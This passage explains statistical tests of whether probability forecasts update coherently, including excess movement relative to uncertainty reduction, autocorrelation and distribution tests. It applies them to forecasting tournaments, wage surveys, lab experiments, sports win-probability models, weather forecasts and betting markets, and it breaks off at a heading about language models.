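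Augenblick and Rabin tried these tests on 100 simulated belief paths of a coherent agent that receives a series of checks, each right 75% of the time. At the 5% level, the simple correlation test wrongly rejected coherence in 67% of samples, and the Ljung–Box and Box–Pierce tests did so in 100%.

Foster and Stine ran into the same problem with 250 simulated series of coherent forecasts, which hardly changed until shortly before the outcome. An ordinary regression of each change on the four before it wrongly suggested that earlier changes predicted later ones. They then fitted the regression only to the data available at each point and used it to predict the next change. For over 90% of the series, these predictions were worse than predicting no change, as they should be for a coherent forecaster. Robust standard errors, which allow for unequal variances, are an easier remedy.

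Autocorrelation tests also ignore the size of the changes, and robust standard errors don't fix this. Imagine two politicians who take turns campaigning. Each has a one in 1,000 chance of making a gaffe on any turn, and whoever makes the first gaffe loses. If the campaign is long, a coherent observer's belief that a particular one will win alternates between about 49.975% and 50.025%, depending on whose turn it is. There is a 90% chance of 100 turns without a gaffe, in which case an autocorrelation test would find 100 perfect reversals and reject coherence. But the total movement would be only about 0.000025, so a tester following the rule that total movement should be at least 3 would not apply the excess-movement test.

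Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent agent would almost certainly produce any given pattern of beliefs in some situation, if the pattern is squeezed into a narrow enough range. A test that ignores scale and rejects the original pattern will also reject the squeezed one, so it would almost certainly reject a coherent agent in that situation.

### A model of four biases

To find out which tests work best, Augenblick and Rabin needed a model of how people go wrong. Theirs changes Bayes' rule by adding two exponents:

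new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

The odds of a claim with probability p are p / (1 − p). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. When both exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule. Changing one exponent at a time gives four biases:

- Base-rate neglect (α below 1) gives too little weight to the earlier belief.
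- Confirmation bias (α above 1) exaggerates the earlier belief.
- Overreaction (β above 1) exaggerates the new evidence.
- Underreaction (β below 1) gives too little weight to the new evidence.

An example of how these differ is the agent that gives a database fault a 20% probability and runs a check that is right 80% of the time. The table shows the agent's belief after the check points to the database and after it points away. The averages assume that the 20% starting belief is correct.

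| Updating | New belief | Average movement | Average uncertainty reduction | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherent | 50% or 6% | 0.042 | 0.042 | 1 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 80% or 1.5% | 0.138 | 0.098 | 1.40 |
| Underreaction (β = ½) | 33% or 11% | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.51 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = ½) | 67% or 11% | 0.075 | 0.022 | 3.45 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 20% or 1.5% | 0.023 | 0.098 | 0.24 |

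Overreaction and base-rate neglect can look alike because both give new evidence too much weight compared with the earlier belief. Both push the ratio above 1, but overreaction makes the agent too certain, while base-rate neglect makes it not certain enough. Underreaction and confirmation bias both push the ratio below 1, but only confirmation bias makes the agent too certain.

A tester who has only the reports can see the ratio but cannot tell which of the two biases produced it. To separate them, the tester needs to know what a coherent agent would have done, which depends on how reliable the evidence was. This is sometimes possible with an AI agent, because the tester can plant evidence of known reliability.

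Augenblick and Rabin prove that the four biases push the ratio in these directions for any single check of this kind, if the agent starts from the correct belief and that belief is not one half. A larger bias usually produces more excess movement in one direction or the other. Underreaction is the exception, because an agent that ignores all evidence never changes its belief and so passes the test.

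Biases can build up or cancel out over a longer path. Augenblick and Rabin simulated agents that start at 50% and see 20 checks, each right 75% of the time, before learning the answer. The table shows normalized excess movement for different values of each exponent, with the other fixed at 1.

| Exponent | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α (earlier belief) | 2.44 | 1.66 | 1.14 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
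| β (new evidence) | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.27 |

For overreaction and underreaction, the ratio happens to be almost the same as the exponent. Base-rate neglect has a much larger effect because the agent discounts its old evidence again at every step and never settles. Confirmation bias has a small effect, which gets slightly smaller between 1.15 and 1.25. This is probably because a strongly biased agent is sometimes almost certain of the wrong answer, and learning the truth then adds a huge movement at the end.

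In the most extreme form of base-rate neglect, α is zero and the agent considers only its latest check. It always reports 75% or 25%, depending on that check. If half the claims are true, each report is well calibrated on its own, since 75% of the claims it rates at 75% are true. Yet the agent's belief keeps moving and its uncertainty never falls, so it clearly fails the excess-movement test. The sequence as a whole is not calibrated in the stricter sense that Wilkinson and Ferro use.

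The same agent can also have opposite biases in different situations. In an experiment in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), people started at 50% and saw one piece of evidence. They updated too much if the evidence was right less than about 64% of the time and too little if it was more reliable. They treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong. An agent that updates like this may move too much early on, when evidence is weak, and too little near the end, so that the overall ratio is close to 1.

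To test whether people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, Augenblick and colleagues group belief changes by how much time remains until the answer becomes known, then regress each group's average movement on its average uncertainty reduction. Coherent beliefs give a line through zero with a slope of 1. With this bias, the line starts above zero and has a slope below 1. The method works for sports and financial contracts because everyone knows roughly when they will end. An AI agent may finish a task early because of what it has found, so it is safer to group its reports by something known at the time, such as the number of steps taken.

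### How often each test catches a fault

Augenblick and Rabin compared the tests on simulated agents with mild versions of the four biases, and on an agent that updates correctly but starts at 60% instead of the correct 50%. Each path had 100 checks, each right 75% of the time. The table shows how often each test rejected coherence at the 5% level with 10, 30 and 100 paths. The autocorrelation test uses one earlier change and robust standard errors.

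| Fault | Excess movement | Autocorrelation | Average drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underreaction (β = 0.85) | 13%, 25%, 63% | 8%, 8%, 14% | 9%, 8%, 8% |
| Overreaction (β = 1.2) | 10%, 23%, 62% | 7%, 8%, 14% | 4%, 3%, 3% |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.95) | 9%, 25%, 70% | 7%, 10%, 24% | 3%, 3%, 3% |
| Confirmation bias (α = 1.2) | 38%, 76%, 100% | 23%, 43%, 87% | 10%, 10%, 10% |
| Wrong starting belief | 5%, 5%, 6% | 7%, 6%, 6% | 11%, 20%, 52% |

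The excess-movement test is the best of the three at catching the four biases, but with 30 paths it still misses mild overreaction more than three times out of four. By extrapolation, catching mild overreaction 90% of the time would take about 200 paths with this test and well over 1,000 with the autocorrelation test. Adding lags makes autocorrelation tests worse. With 100 paths, the one-lag version catches confirmation bias 87% of the time, the two-lag version 51%, and the five-lag version only 4%.

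The average-drift test fails to detect the biases because these agents start at 50% and are as likely to err upward as downward. It is better at detecting the wrong starting belief, which has to fall by 10 points on average before the end. The excess-movement test misses this fault. The agent's beliefs are always a little too high, so they tend to fall, but falls toward 50% from above roughly cancel falls away from it from below. Augenblick and Rabin think missing this fault may be an advantage for researchers who care more about flawed reasoning than about bad starting beliefs.

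All four biases make beliefs drift toward or away from one half, which is what the excess-movement test measures, so these results do not show that it is the best test in general. Augenblick and Rabin expect the autocorrelation test to do better if an agent overreacts and soon corrects itself, and the average-drift test to do better if an agent always moves toward one particular answer.

The tests also differ in how often they reject a coherent agent. When each check was right between 55% and 75% of the time, the tests in the table had false alarm rates of 5% to 7%. When each check was right 95% of the time, the excess-movement test wrongly rejected coherence in 35% of samples with 10 paths, 15% with 30 and 5% with 100. The autocorrelation test was about as bad, at 37%, 13% and 7%. The average-drift test stayed at 5%.

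Strong evidence causes false alarms because it makes reversals rare. Suppose a coherent agent starts at 50% and sees a check that is right 95% of the time. It moves to 95% or 5%. A second check that agrees moves it slightly closer to certainty, while one that disagrees returns it to 50%. The second check disagrees only 9.5% of the time, so in about 37% of samples with 10 paths, none of the paths includes a disagreement. The tester then sees many small moves away from 50% and none of the large moves back.

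The rule that total movement should be at least 3 helps only partly. Ten resolving paths that start at 50% have an average total movement of 2.5, so a tester following the rule would usually not run the test. Thirty such paths average 7.5, well above the minimum, but still produce false alarms 15% of the time. This matters for AI agents because a single failing program can take them from doubt to near certainty.

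### Testing whole probability distributions

Agents also forecast quantities, such as how many hours a repair will take, and may give a probability for every possible value. Foster and Stine turn such forecasts into ordinary belief paths by choosing a threshold and tracking the probability that the quantity will fall below it. But a single threshold can miss a fault. Suppose an agent first considers every repair time from 0 to 10 hours equally likely, then always narrows its forecast to between 2.5 and 7.5 hours without learning anything. The probability of a repair under 5 hours stays at 50% and the expected time at 5 hours, so testing either number doesn't reveal the fault.

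The method that Wilkinson and Ferro published in 2026 tests the whole distribution. For each pair of successive forecasts, the tester takes three steps.

1. Draw a random value from the later forecast.
2. Find the share of the earlier forecast's probability that lies below this value.
3. Record that share, which is a number between 0 and 1.

If the forecasts are coherent, the recorded numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are independent of one another. This follows from the martingale property, which is that a random draw from the later forecast, averaged over everything that forecast might be, has the same distribution as the earlier forecast. The agent that always narrows its forecast produces only numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, and a standard test of uniformity, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, can detect this.

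The numbers are exactly uniform for a coherent forecaster, so the test needs no large-sample approximation and can keep its false alarm rate at the stated level even with few forecasts. It also works for yes-or-no claims if the tester adds another random draw to spread out the results. But random draws add noise, so two testers can get different results from the same reports. Wilkinson and Ferro illustrate the method with worked examples but do not estimate how often it catches a fault.

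One example is a forecaster who moves only halfway from the previous forecast to the best available one. The recorded numbers then depend on the earlier forecasts, when they should be independent of them. Another forecaster always has the right expected value but thinks the standard deviation of each coming shock is twice its true size. Tests of the expected values cannot detect this, but the recorded numbers cluster around one half, most clearly in the last few revisions.

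In a third example, three successive forecasts pass when the tester compares each with the next, but fail when the tester compares the first with the third. A tester should therefore also compare forecasts that are further apart.

The method has two versions. One compares the forecasts with one another to check whether they form a martingale, which doesn't require the outcome. The other also tests calibration, by finding where the true value falls in the last forecast and adding that number to the others. The outcome affects only this one number, so a long sequence of coherent forecasts would probably still pass if the tester mistakenly used the outcome of an unrelated question, as Wilkinson and Ferro point out. To find out whether an agent's forecasts match reality, the tester should collect the final numbers from many sequences and test them separately.

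## What the tests show about human forecasters

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to forecasts from a tournament in which volunteers predicted geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. The organizers recruited the volunteers through the email lists of scientific societies, research centers and alumni associations. Forecasters chose their own questions and could revise a probability whenever they liked. They earned money for taking part, regardless of their accuracy.

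The data contain 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 people about 291 events. The average forecaster made 119 reports on 55 events, or about two per event, so most of these belief paths are short.

On average, beliefs moved 20% more than uncertainty fell, a ratio of 1.20. Z is 4.22 in the 2019 draft's table and 4.04 in its text, but chance would rarely produce either value, even allowing for forecasters reading the same news. Brown and Chan also give 1.2 as the largest ratio in the version published in 2021.

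About 64% of forecasters had positive excess movement, so a handful of erratic people probably did not produce the whole result. Coherent forecasters would not necessarily split evenly, though, because a few large positive values from surprises can balance many small negative ones. Augenblick and Rabin left out the data from 2015, when the organizers had opened the tournament to the general public and many people took part only occasionally. Excess movement was even higher that year.

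### What adding the outcomes changes

Most forecasters did not come back to enter 0% or 100% once they knew the answer, so Augenblick and Rabin added the outcome to the end of each path. They also give the results without the added outcomes.

| | Average movement per step | Average uncertainty reduction per step | Excess movement | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With outcomes | 0.0820 | 0.0683 | 0.0137 | 1.20 |
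| Without outcomes | 0.0409 | 0.0311 | 0.0098 | 1.32 |

Leaving out the outcomes lowers the excess by less than a third but lowers the average uncertainty reduction by more than half, so the ratio rises. The uncertainty reduction falls so much because learning the answer removes all the remaining uncertainty at once.

The final step, from the last report to the outcome, tests calibration. A rough calculation from these averages and the number of paths gives a ratio of about 1.16 for that step alone, which means the last reports were too close to certainty. In the same calculation, that step accounts for about 60% of the total excess. A tester who never learned the outcomes would therefore miss that part, but would still see beliefs moving too much between reports.

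The lower ratio is the safer one to quote, because forecasters decided for themselves when to report, and adding the outcomes corrects for that.

### Noise and stable differences between people

Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much readout noise would produce this result if the forecasters were coherent. Noise adds twice its variance to the excess, so an excess of 0.0137 requires an average noise variance of about 0.0069, or a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points.

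But reports cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so errors must be small near certainty and larger in the middle to make up for it. When Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this, they got a standard deviation of 13 points at 50%, which means that someone who believed 50% would report less than 37% or more than 63% about a third of the time. They consider this implausible, and add that errors this large might be better treated as a fault to detect than as noise to remove.

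Individual scores were also fairly stable. A coherent forecaster's excess movement in the first half of a year cannot predict their excess movement in the second half. In the tournament, the correlation between the two was 0.23. It rose to 0.55 when people with more reports counted for more, and to 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of reports. This increase makes sense because luck has a large effect on a score based on only a few reports.

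The stability makes it hard to blame the result on a run of unusual events. Noise could still explain it, since someone who reports carelessly in the spring probably does so in the autumn too. The stability also doesn't distinguish bad updating from a lasting misunderstanding of how world politics works.

### Wage expectations

Brown and Chan found a ratio of 5.18 for wage expectations, far higher than the tournament's. They used a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that questions a representative sample of Americans every four months, up to three times each. Respondents name the best wage offer they might receive in the next four months, then divide 100% among six wage ranges around that figure. Because the ranges shift with each answer, Brown and Chan fitted a smooth curve to each later answer and used it to calculate the probabilities for the earlier ranges.

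Across 2,456 people, movement summed over all six ranges averaged 0.936, and uncertainty reduction averaged 0.181. For comparison, someone who splits their belief equally between two ranges, and later splits it equally between two other ranges, has a movement of 1 and an uncertainty reduction of 0.

One respondent gave no chance to offers above $33,000 and later gave a 90% chance to offers above $36,000. Between 22% and 37% of updates, depending on what counts as likely, raised a range from zero probability to likely. Brown and Chan expected people who had received real job offers to do better, but their ratio was 5.32, compared with 5.14 for everyone else. Merging the six ranges into two raised the overall ratio to 5.66.

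To find out whether noise could explain this, Brown and Chan first showed that only errors in the earlier of two reports matter. An error in the later report adds equally to movement and to the apparent reduction in uncertainty, so it cancels out. They therefore fitted the curve to the later answers.

Brown and Chan then simulated coherent respondents who misreport their earlier beliefs. To match the data, each respondent had to misreport by a total of 116 percentage points across the six ranges, out of a possible 200. For example, a person who believed 70% for one range would report 12% and spread the other 58 points over the remaining ranges. The simulation gives everyone an error of the same size, and the average error could be smaller if some people made much larger ones. They conclude that noise is unlikely to be the only explanation.

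A bigger problem is that each survey asks about a new four-month period, so two answers concern the same thing only if the person's wage prospects have stayed the same. Brown and Chan found no significant change in the offers people reported from one survey to the next, but this is a check on averages, so it cannot show that any one person's prospects were stable. Someone who has just been promoted, for example, has good reason to expect different offers.

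Wrong starting beliefs can also raise the ratio. Brown and Chan give the example of people who believe something is 70% likely when it happens half the time, then learn whether it happened. Their average movement is 0.29 and their average uncertainty reduction is 0.21, a ratio of 1.38, although they updated perfectly. The wage result is therefore weaker evidence of bad updating than the tournament result, even though its ratio is much higher.

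### Weak and strong evidence

In the tournament and the wage survey, nobody knew how far beliefs should have moved. Augenblick and colleagues did know in their experiment, because they set the probabilities themselves. Their participants overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence.

Researchers told 500 online participants about two decks of cards, one green and one purple. In one round, the green deck might be 55% spades and the purple deck 55% diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability that it came from each deck. If the card in this example was a spade, the correct probability for the green deck would be 55%. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, partly so that people could not rely on round numbers. Five randomly chosen participants received a bonus of $10 or $100, and better answers improved their chance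 of getting $100.

The experiment used 16 strengths of evidence, from cards that were right 50.5% of the time to cards that were right 95.3% of the time, and produced about 4,000 answers. Augenblick and colleagues measured strength by the logarithm of the odds, S = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often the evidence is right. They found that people responded, on average, as if the strength were

0.88 × S^0.76

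The exponent is below 1, so the formula pulls strong and weak evidence toward a moderate strength. Converting the results back into probabilities gives the following beliefs.

| How often the evidence is right (also the correct belief) | Belief according to the formula |
| --- | --- |
| 50.5% | 51.1% |
| 55% | 56.5% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 95.3% | 88% |

In a 2019 survey of more than 500 earlier experimental treatments of this kind, the economist Daniel Benjamin concluded that underreaction to evidence was by far a more common bias than overreaction. But whenever those experiments showed people a single piece of evidence, it was right at least 60% of the time, so the experiments hardly tested the weaker evidence that people overreact to.

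Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people can tell which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they shift their estimate of its strength toward a typical value. The differences between participants fit this explanation. Those who scored higher on a short reasoning test overreacted less to weak evidence and underreacted less to strong evidence. Participants also improved in both respects over the 12 rounds.

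The same mistake affected which evidence people bought. When they could buy up to three cards, most bought at least one that was right only 55% of the time and was not worth its price. When cards were right 73% of the time and buying three was best, 81% bought fewer than three.

A follow-up experiment varied the starting probability and found the same pattern, along with modest base-rate neglect, which also makes beliefs move too much. Another experiment asked 500 basketball fans to predict the winners of imaginary games as the score changed. A basket in the first quarter is only weak evidence of who will win, but one in the fourth is much stronger. Fans overreacted in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, switching in the third.

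The excess-movement test could not have found the bias in the original card experiment. Everyone started at 50%, and the test gives zero weight to changes from that starting point, so the experimenters had to compare people's answers with the correct ones.

### Clues that mean nothing

*Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to information that should not change their beliefs. Participants read about a series of thefts in a small town and judged which of two suspects was guilty. In each of ten rounds, they had a 45% chance of seeing a clue that pointed to the thief, a 30% chance of one that pointed to the other suspect, and a 25% chance of one that mentioned neither. The experimenters explained these probabilities, so participants had been told that clues mentioning neither suspect were equally likely whoever was guilty.

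Another group read the same story but saw a message saying there was no new information in place of each irrelevant clue. The remaining participants solved the same problem with colored balls from an urn, where the white balls were irrelevant. In total, 379 people took part.

| Condition | How often people changed their report after an irrelevant round | Average change, counting no change as zero | Share of people who reset toward 50% after irrelevant rounds |
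| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story with irrelevant clues | 76% | 14 points | 45% |
| Balls from an urn | 64% | 10 points | 31% |
| Story with "no new information" messages | 62% | 5 points | 11% |

The last column counts people who otherwise updated roughly by Bayes' rule, even if they gave the relevant clues too much or too little weight. In the story with irrelevant clues, many people went back to exactly 50% even after the earlier clues had made them fairly confident.

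The excess-movement test is best at detecting resets like this. If someone goes from 80% to 50%, their movement is 0.09 and their uncertainty rises by 0.09, so the excess is 0.18. Resetting also wastes evidence. In a simulation by Albertazzi and colleagues, agents stopped once they were at least 95% sure of either suspect. The median agent needed 78 rounds if it reset as often as the people who saw irrelevant clues, and 45 if it reset as often as those who saw the "no new information" message.

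The explanation for overreaction to weak evidence does not cover this result, because it applies only when people know which way the evidence points, and an irrelevant clue points neither way. Albertazzi and colleagues leave open why people respond to such a clue by giving up what they had already learned.

Their results also give a rough idea of ordinary readout noise. People who were told there was nothing new still changed their report by 5 points on average. For noise to explain the tournament result, coherent forecasters at 50% would have to make errors with a standard deviation of 13 points, and two reports of the same belief would then typically differ by about 15 points. The tasks were very different, but the comparison supports Augenblick and Rabin's view that noise does not explain their result.

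### Forecasts that change too slowly

Research on professional economic forecasts has often found the opposite fault. In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus studied repeated forecasts of the same quantity, such as economic growth in a particular year. He found that revisions tended to continue in the same direction, so a forecaster who had just lowered a figure was likely to lower it again. The forecasts were too smooth because forecasters took too long to account fully for surprises.

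In 2015, Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko found a similar delay in the average forecasts of groups of professionals. But an average can change too slowly even if every member of the group is coherent. Suppose half the group learns on Monday that inflation will be 3% instead of 2%, and the other half learns it on Tuesday. The average rises from 2% to 2.5% on Monday and to 3% on Tuesday. Anyone who knew how the news spreads could have predicted Tuesday's change, although each forecaster made a single, justified revision.

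Pedro Bordalo and colleagues found in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020) that individual professional forecasters overreacted to news about most of the economic quantities in the study, even where the average forecast underreacted. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry found in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020) that forecasts respond too little at first when the economy changes, and later overshoot.

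The tournament results are therefore easier to reconcile with the economic ones than they first appear. Augenblick and Rabin tested each person's own beliefs, so averaging across people could not slow the revisions. The tests also look for different faults. Nordhaus checked whether revisions continue in the same direction, while the excess-movement test checks whether beliefs drift toward one half. A forecaster can have both faults. For example, someone who always slides from 90% to 80%, 70% and then 60% makes smooth, predictable revisions. Their movement is only 0.03, but their uncertainty rises by 0.15, which gives an excess movement of 0.18.

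The strength of the evidence may explain part of the remaining difference. A tournament forecaster who follows a treaty negotiation for months sees a lot of news that hardly affects the chances of a treaty, and people overreact to weak evidence like this. An official statistic can be much more informative about the economy. But Augenblick and Rabin did not measure how informative the tournament's news was, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

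In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied four years of the same tournament and found that the most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. Less accurate forecasters tended either to confirm their original forecast or to make rare, large revisions. This is partly because people who made small revisions had better forecasts to begin with, and so had less to correct.

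A forecaster can keep movement low by taking small steps and still be incoherent. If someone always goes from 50% to 80% in thirty one-point steps, their movement is 0.003 while their uncertainty falls by 0.09, and anyone who has watched them before can predict every step.

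## Baseball odds, weather forecasts and betting prices

Human forecasters get tired and may defend opinions they have already given, but a formula's faults must come from its design or its data. Augenblick and Rabin tested the win probabilities that the baseball website FanGraphs publishes after every play.

### A baseball formula that moves too little

FanGraphs estimates a team's chance of winning from similar situations in games from about the last ten years, matched on details such as the inning and the number of outs. The estimate is the share of those games that the team in the same position won. In a May 2008 game, for example, a home run that tied the score at 6–6 in the eighth inning raised the San Diego Padres' chance of winning from 26.8% to 59.6%.

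Augenblick and Rabin collected the probabilities for 11,753 games from the 2006 to 2010 seasons, with about 79 changes per game. Movement averaged 0.232 per game, while uncertainty fell by about 0.249, a ratio of 0.931 (Z ≈ −9.4). Without any knowledge of the formula or of baseball, they could therefore conclude that the probabilities were too close to 50% on average and tended to drift toward whichever team the formula already favored.

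Augenblick and Rabin suggest three ways in which a sensible formula could fail the test:

- Baseball may have changed. If teams leading 3–1 in the ninth inning used to win 90% of the time and now always win, the formula still says 90%.
- The formula may define "similar" too narrowly. It then relies on a few past games, and its estimates jump around by chance.
- The formula may define "similar" too broadly, and so drop information it used earlier. Suppose teams that lead 2–0 always win, but teams that lead 2–1 win only 75% of the time. When the score goes from 2–0 to 2–1, the formula drops from 100% to 75%, although this team is still certain to win.

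Only the first explanation clearly fits the result. Chance errors raise the ratio, and so does the drop from 100% to 75%. That drop has a movement of 0.0625, while uncertainty rises by 0.1875. In the third case, each probability is still well calibrated on its own, as it was for the agent that uses only its latest check.

### Repairing a basketball forecast

Foster and Stine found the opposite fault in two models they built to predict professional basketball games. The first uses only the score and which team is at home, so it treats a five-point lead in the first quarter the same as one with ten seconds left. The second gives the score more weight as the game goes on. They fitted both models to 3,461 games and tested them on 1,161 games from the following season, with the score recorded every 15 seconds.

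Each path starts at 50%, before the model learns which team is at home, and ends with the result. Average movement should therefore be 0.25.

| Forecast | Average movement in the test games | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score only | 0.437 | 0.1649 |
| Score and time | 0.377 | 0.1598 |
| Score and time, after filtering | 0.253 | 0.1589 |

Even the second model's forecasts moved about 50% too much, probably partly because teams take turns with the ball. One team's basket is often followed by the other's, and the model adjusts its forecast fully after each.

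The last row shows the effect of a martingale filter, which corrects the forecasts without changing the model. The filter treats each forecast as a weighted sum of pieces of news. A piece of news is the part of a forecast that earlier forecasts did not predict. A coherent forecaster gives each piece the same weight in every later forecast, because a planned change in weight would be a predictable revision. The filter keeps the weights constant in three steps.

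1. Use many games to estimate how much weight each forecast gives to each piece of news.
2. Average the weights for each piece over all the forecasts made since it arrived.
3. Rebuild the forecasts using these averages.

Suppose three successive forecasts give an early basket weights of 3, 2 and 1, when the correct weight is 1.5. The squared errors in the weights total 2.75. The filter uses a weight of 2 every time, which reduces the total to 0.75. Foster and Stine prove that the filter never increases the total expected squared error over the whole path. It can still make the forecasts for a particular game worse, and it sometimes produces probabilities below 0% or above 100%. It also cannot correct a weight that is wrong by the same amount throughout.

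Removing nearly all the excess movement lowered the mean squared error by only about 0.6%. So a forecast can be clearly incoherent but lose little accuracy as a result.

### When forecasts move

Foster and Stine track the probability that a quantity will fall below a threshold, and call the resulting series a threshold martingale. A tester can use these series to combine forecasts of different quantities. Suppose a shop forecasts demand for many holiday gifts. For each gift, the tester picks a threshold that demand has, say, a 75% chance of staying below, according to the first forecast. The thresholds differ, but every path starts at 75%, so average movement should be 0.1875. In Foster and Stine's 250 simulated series, it was 0.179, well within sampling error.

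The timing of the movement also shows when useful information arrives. If the forecasts barely move until a month before the holidays, the shop gains little by delaying its order from six months ahead to one month ahead.

*Probability Paths and the Structure of Predictions over Time* (Lin, Sheng and Goel, 2021) compares week-ahead rain forecasts for Australian cities that all started at about 35%. In summer the forecasts swung considerably from day to day, while in winter they usually changed little until just before the date. The average forecast stayed near 35% in both seasons. If the forecasts were coherent, their total movement, including the final step to the outcome, would also average about 0.23 in both. A tester who looked only at the first few days might wrongly conclude that the summer forecasts were unstable or the winter ones sluggish.

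*Efficient probability sequences* (Regnier, 2014) reports the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts for Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Four days ahead, the center gave New York City a 14% chance of winds above 34 knots on October 29. Its next four daily forecasts were 31%, 42%, 80% and 92%, and the winds came. Counting the outcome, the probability rose five times in a row, but this is weak evidence of drift because 14% of coherent paths that start at 14% must end at 100%, and a famous storm is likely to be one of them.

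Regnier also warns against mixing up forecasts of different events. On successive days, the center's forecasts for the day starting two days ahead went from 6% to 42% to below 1%. Each was about a different day, so the martingale property does not apply to them.

### Betting prices

On Betfair, a British betting exchange, people bet against one another, and the odds they agree on imply a probability. Augenblick and Rabin tested these probabilities for 286,257 events in five sports from 2006 to 2014. They used only bets placed during play and at most one price per minute. The ratio was 1.046.

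Most of the excess came from very small trades. Excluding trades below 1% of the average size lowered the ratio to 1.012, and excluding those below 10% lowered it to 1.004. USC CESR's *Movement and Uncertainty Resolution in Beliefs*, a seminar abstract for an earlier version, also attributes the excess to rapid price changes. These can be readout noise, because if some trades go through at the buyers' price and others at the sellers', the recorded probability moves even if traders' beliefs stay the same. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points would explain the whole excess, whereas explaining the human forecasters' excess would take about 8 points.

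Prices can have a ratio near 1 without being coherent throughout. Augenblick and colleagues divided the games into 24 time windows and regressed movement on uncertainty reduction. For coherent prices, this regression gives a constant of 0 and a slope of 1.

| Market | Constant | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soccer | 0.0009 | 0.918 |
| Basketball | 0.0018 | 0.806 |
| Baseball | 0.0026 | 0.889 |
| Hockey | 0.0018 | 0.945 |
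| American football | 0.0015 | 0.912 |
| S&P 500 options, adjusted for risk | 0.0060 | 0.733 |

In every sport, prices moved too much early in the game, when the news was weak, and too little later, when it was strong. This matches how people responded to weak and strong evidence in experiments. A price that rose 3 percentage points and fell back for no reason would add 0.0018 in each window, which is the size of the constant. The slope for hockey is the least certain, because it is not significantly below 1 when the games are divided into 12 windows.

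In basketball, the two faults almost cancel. The constant adds 24 × 0.0018, or about 0.043, to the movement over a whole game. The low slope subtracts 19.4% of the uncertainty reduction from that movement, which is also about 0.043 if uncertainty falls by 0.22. Augenblick and Rabin's overall ratio for basketball was 0.99, which on its own would not reveal either fault.

The last row of the table comes from options, which are in effect bets on the future level of the US stock market. Their prices also moved too much until about two weeks before the options expired. The prices need adjusting because investors pay extra for bets that pay off in bad times, which makes bad times look more likely than investors believe they are.

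The price of even a simple bet may differ from what traders believe, so a market could fail the test because of how it sets prices. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices for political events on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%. If a price is 70% when the true chance is 80%, the final step from the price to the outcome has an average excess movement of −0.04. Such a market could have a ratio below 1 even if every trader updated correctly.

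### Using one forecast to predict another's revisions

The tests so far check for drift using only a forecaster's own probabilities. A stronger test uses a second source to predict the forecaster's revisions. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, used betting prices to predict revisions to a US National Weather Service forecast.

Kalshi offers bets on which range the next day's high temperature will fall in, such as 82–83°F. Together, the prices give a probability distribution, and Crosier used its mean as the market's forecast. The government forecast was the National Blend of Models, which combines several weather models and updates hourly. Crosier fitted this equation:

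next revision of the blend = a + β × (market's forecast − blend's current forecast) + error

If the blend already used all the information in the market's prices, β would be zero. Across seven cities and 112,491 observations, β was 0.042, with a t-statistic of 15.9. When the market's forecast was 1°F warmer than the blend's, the blend's next revision was 0.042°F higher on average than when the two agreed. In individual cities, β ranged from 0.035 to 0.079.

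Unlike the excess-movement test, this one works on expected temperatures without their variance.

The market was also more accurate than the blend. At the end of its first hour of trading, its typical error was 2.44°F, compared with 2.70°F. But a weighted combination of six public forecasts came within about 3% of the market, so much of the market's advantage probably came from public information not fully reflected in the blend.

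This does not show that the blend misuses its inputs, because betting prices are not among them. This method tests an agent's updating only if the agent has already seen the second source. Otherwise, a predictable revision shows only that someone with both sources could do better.

### Why a tiny fault can look so significant

Three of Augenblick and Rabin's results show how little Z reveals about the size of a fault.

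| Source | Belief changes | Ratio | Z, ignoring its sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human forecasters | 593,218 | 1.20 | 4.22 |
| FanGraphs | 926,083 | 0.931 | 9.40 |
| Betfair | 7,422,530 | 1.046 | 19.55 |

Betfair has the smallest fault but by far the largest Z, mainly because its sample is so large. With one hundredth of the events, about 2,900, the same fault would give a Z of about 2, barely enough to reject coherence at the 5% level. Z is lower for the human forecasters partly because thousands of them answered the same 291 questions, so their errors are not independent.

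A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no fault. With millions of observations, even a trivial fault or a little noise in the prices can make it extremely small, so a tester should also report the size of the fault. For the temperature forecasts, a typical disagreement of 1.49°F between the market and the blend predicts a revision of only 0.063°F, while a typical revision is 0.43°F. The disagreement therefore explains only about 2% of the variance in the blend's hourly revisions, despite the t-statistic of 15.9.

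The size also depends on the period the tester measures. By its final update, the blend had closed about 15% of its gap to the market. FanGraphs' excess movement is only −0.00022 per play, but over a whole game its odds move 7% too little.

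## Language models that change their beliefs without new evidence

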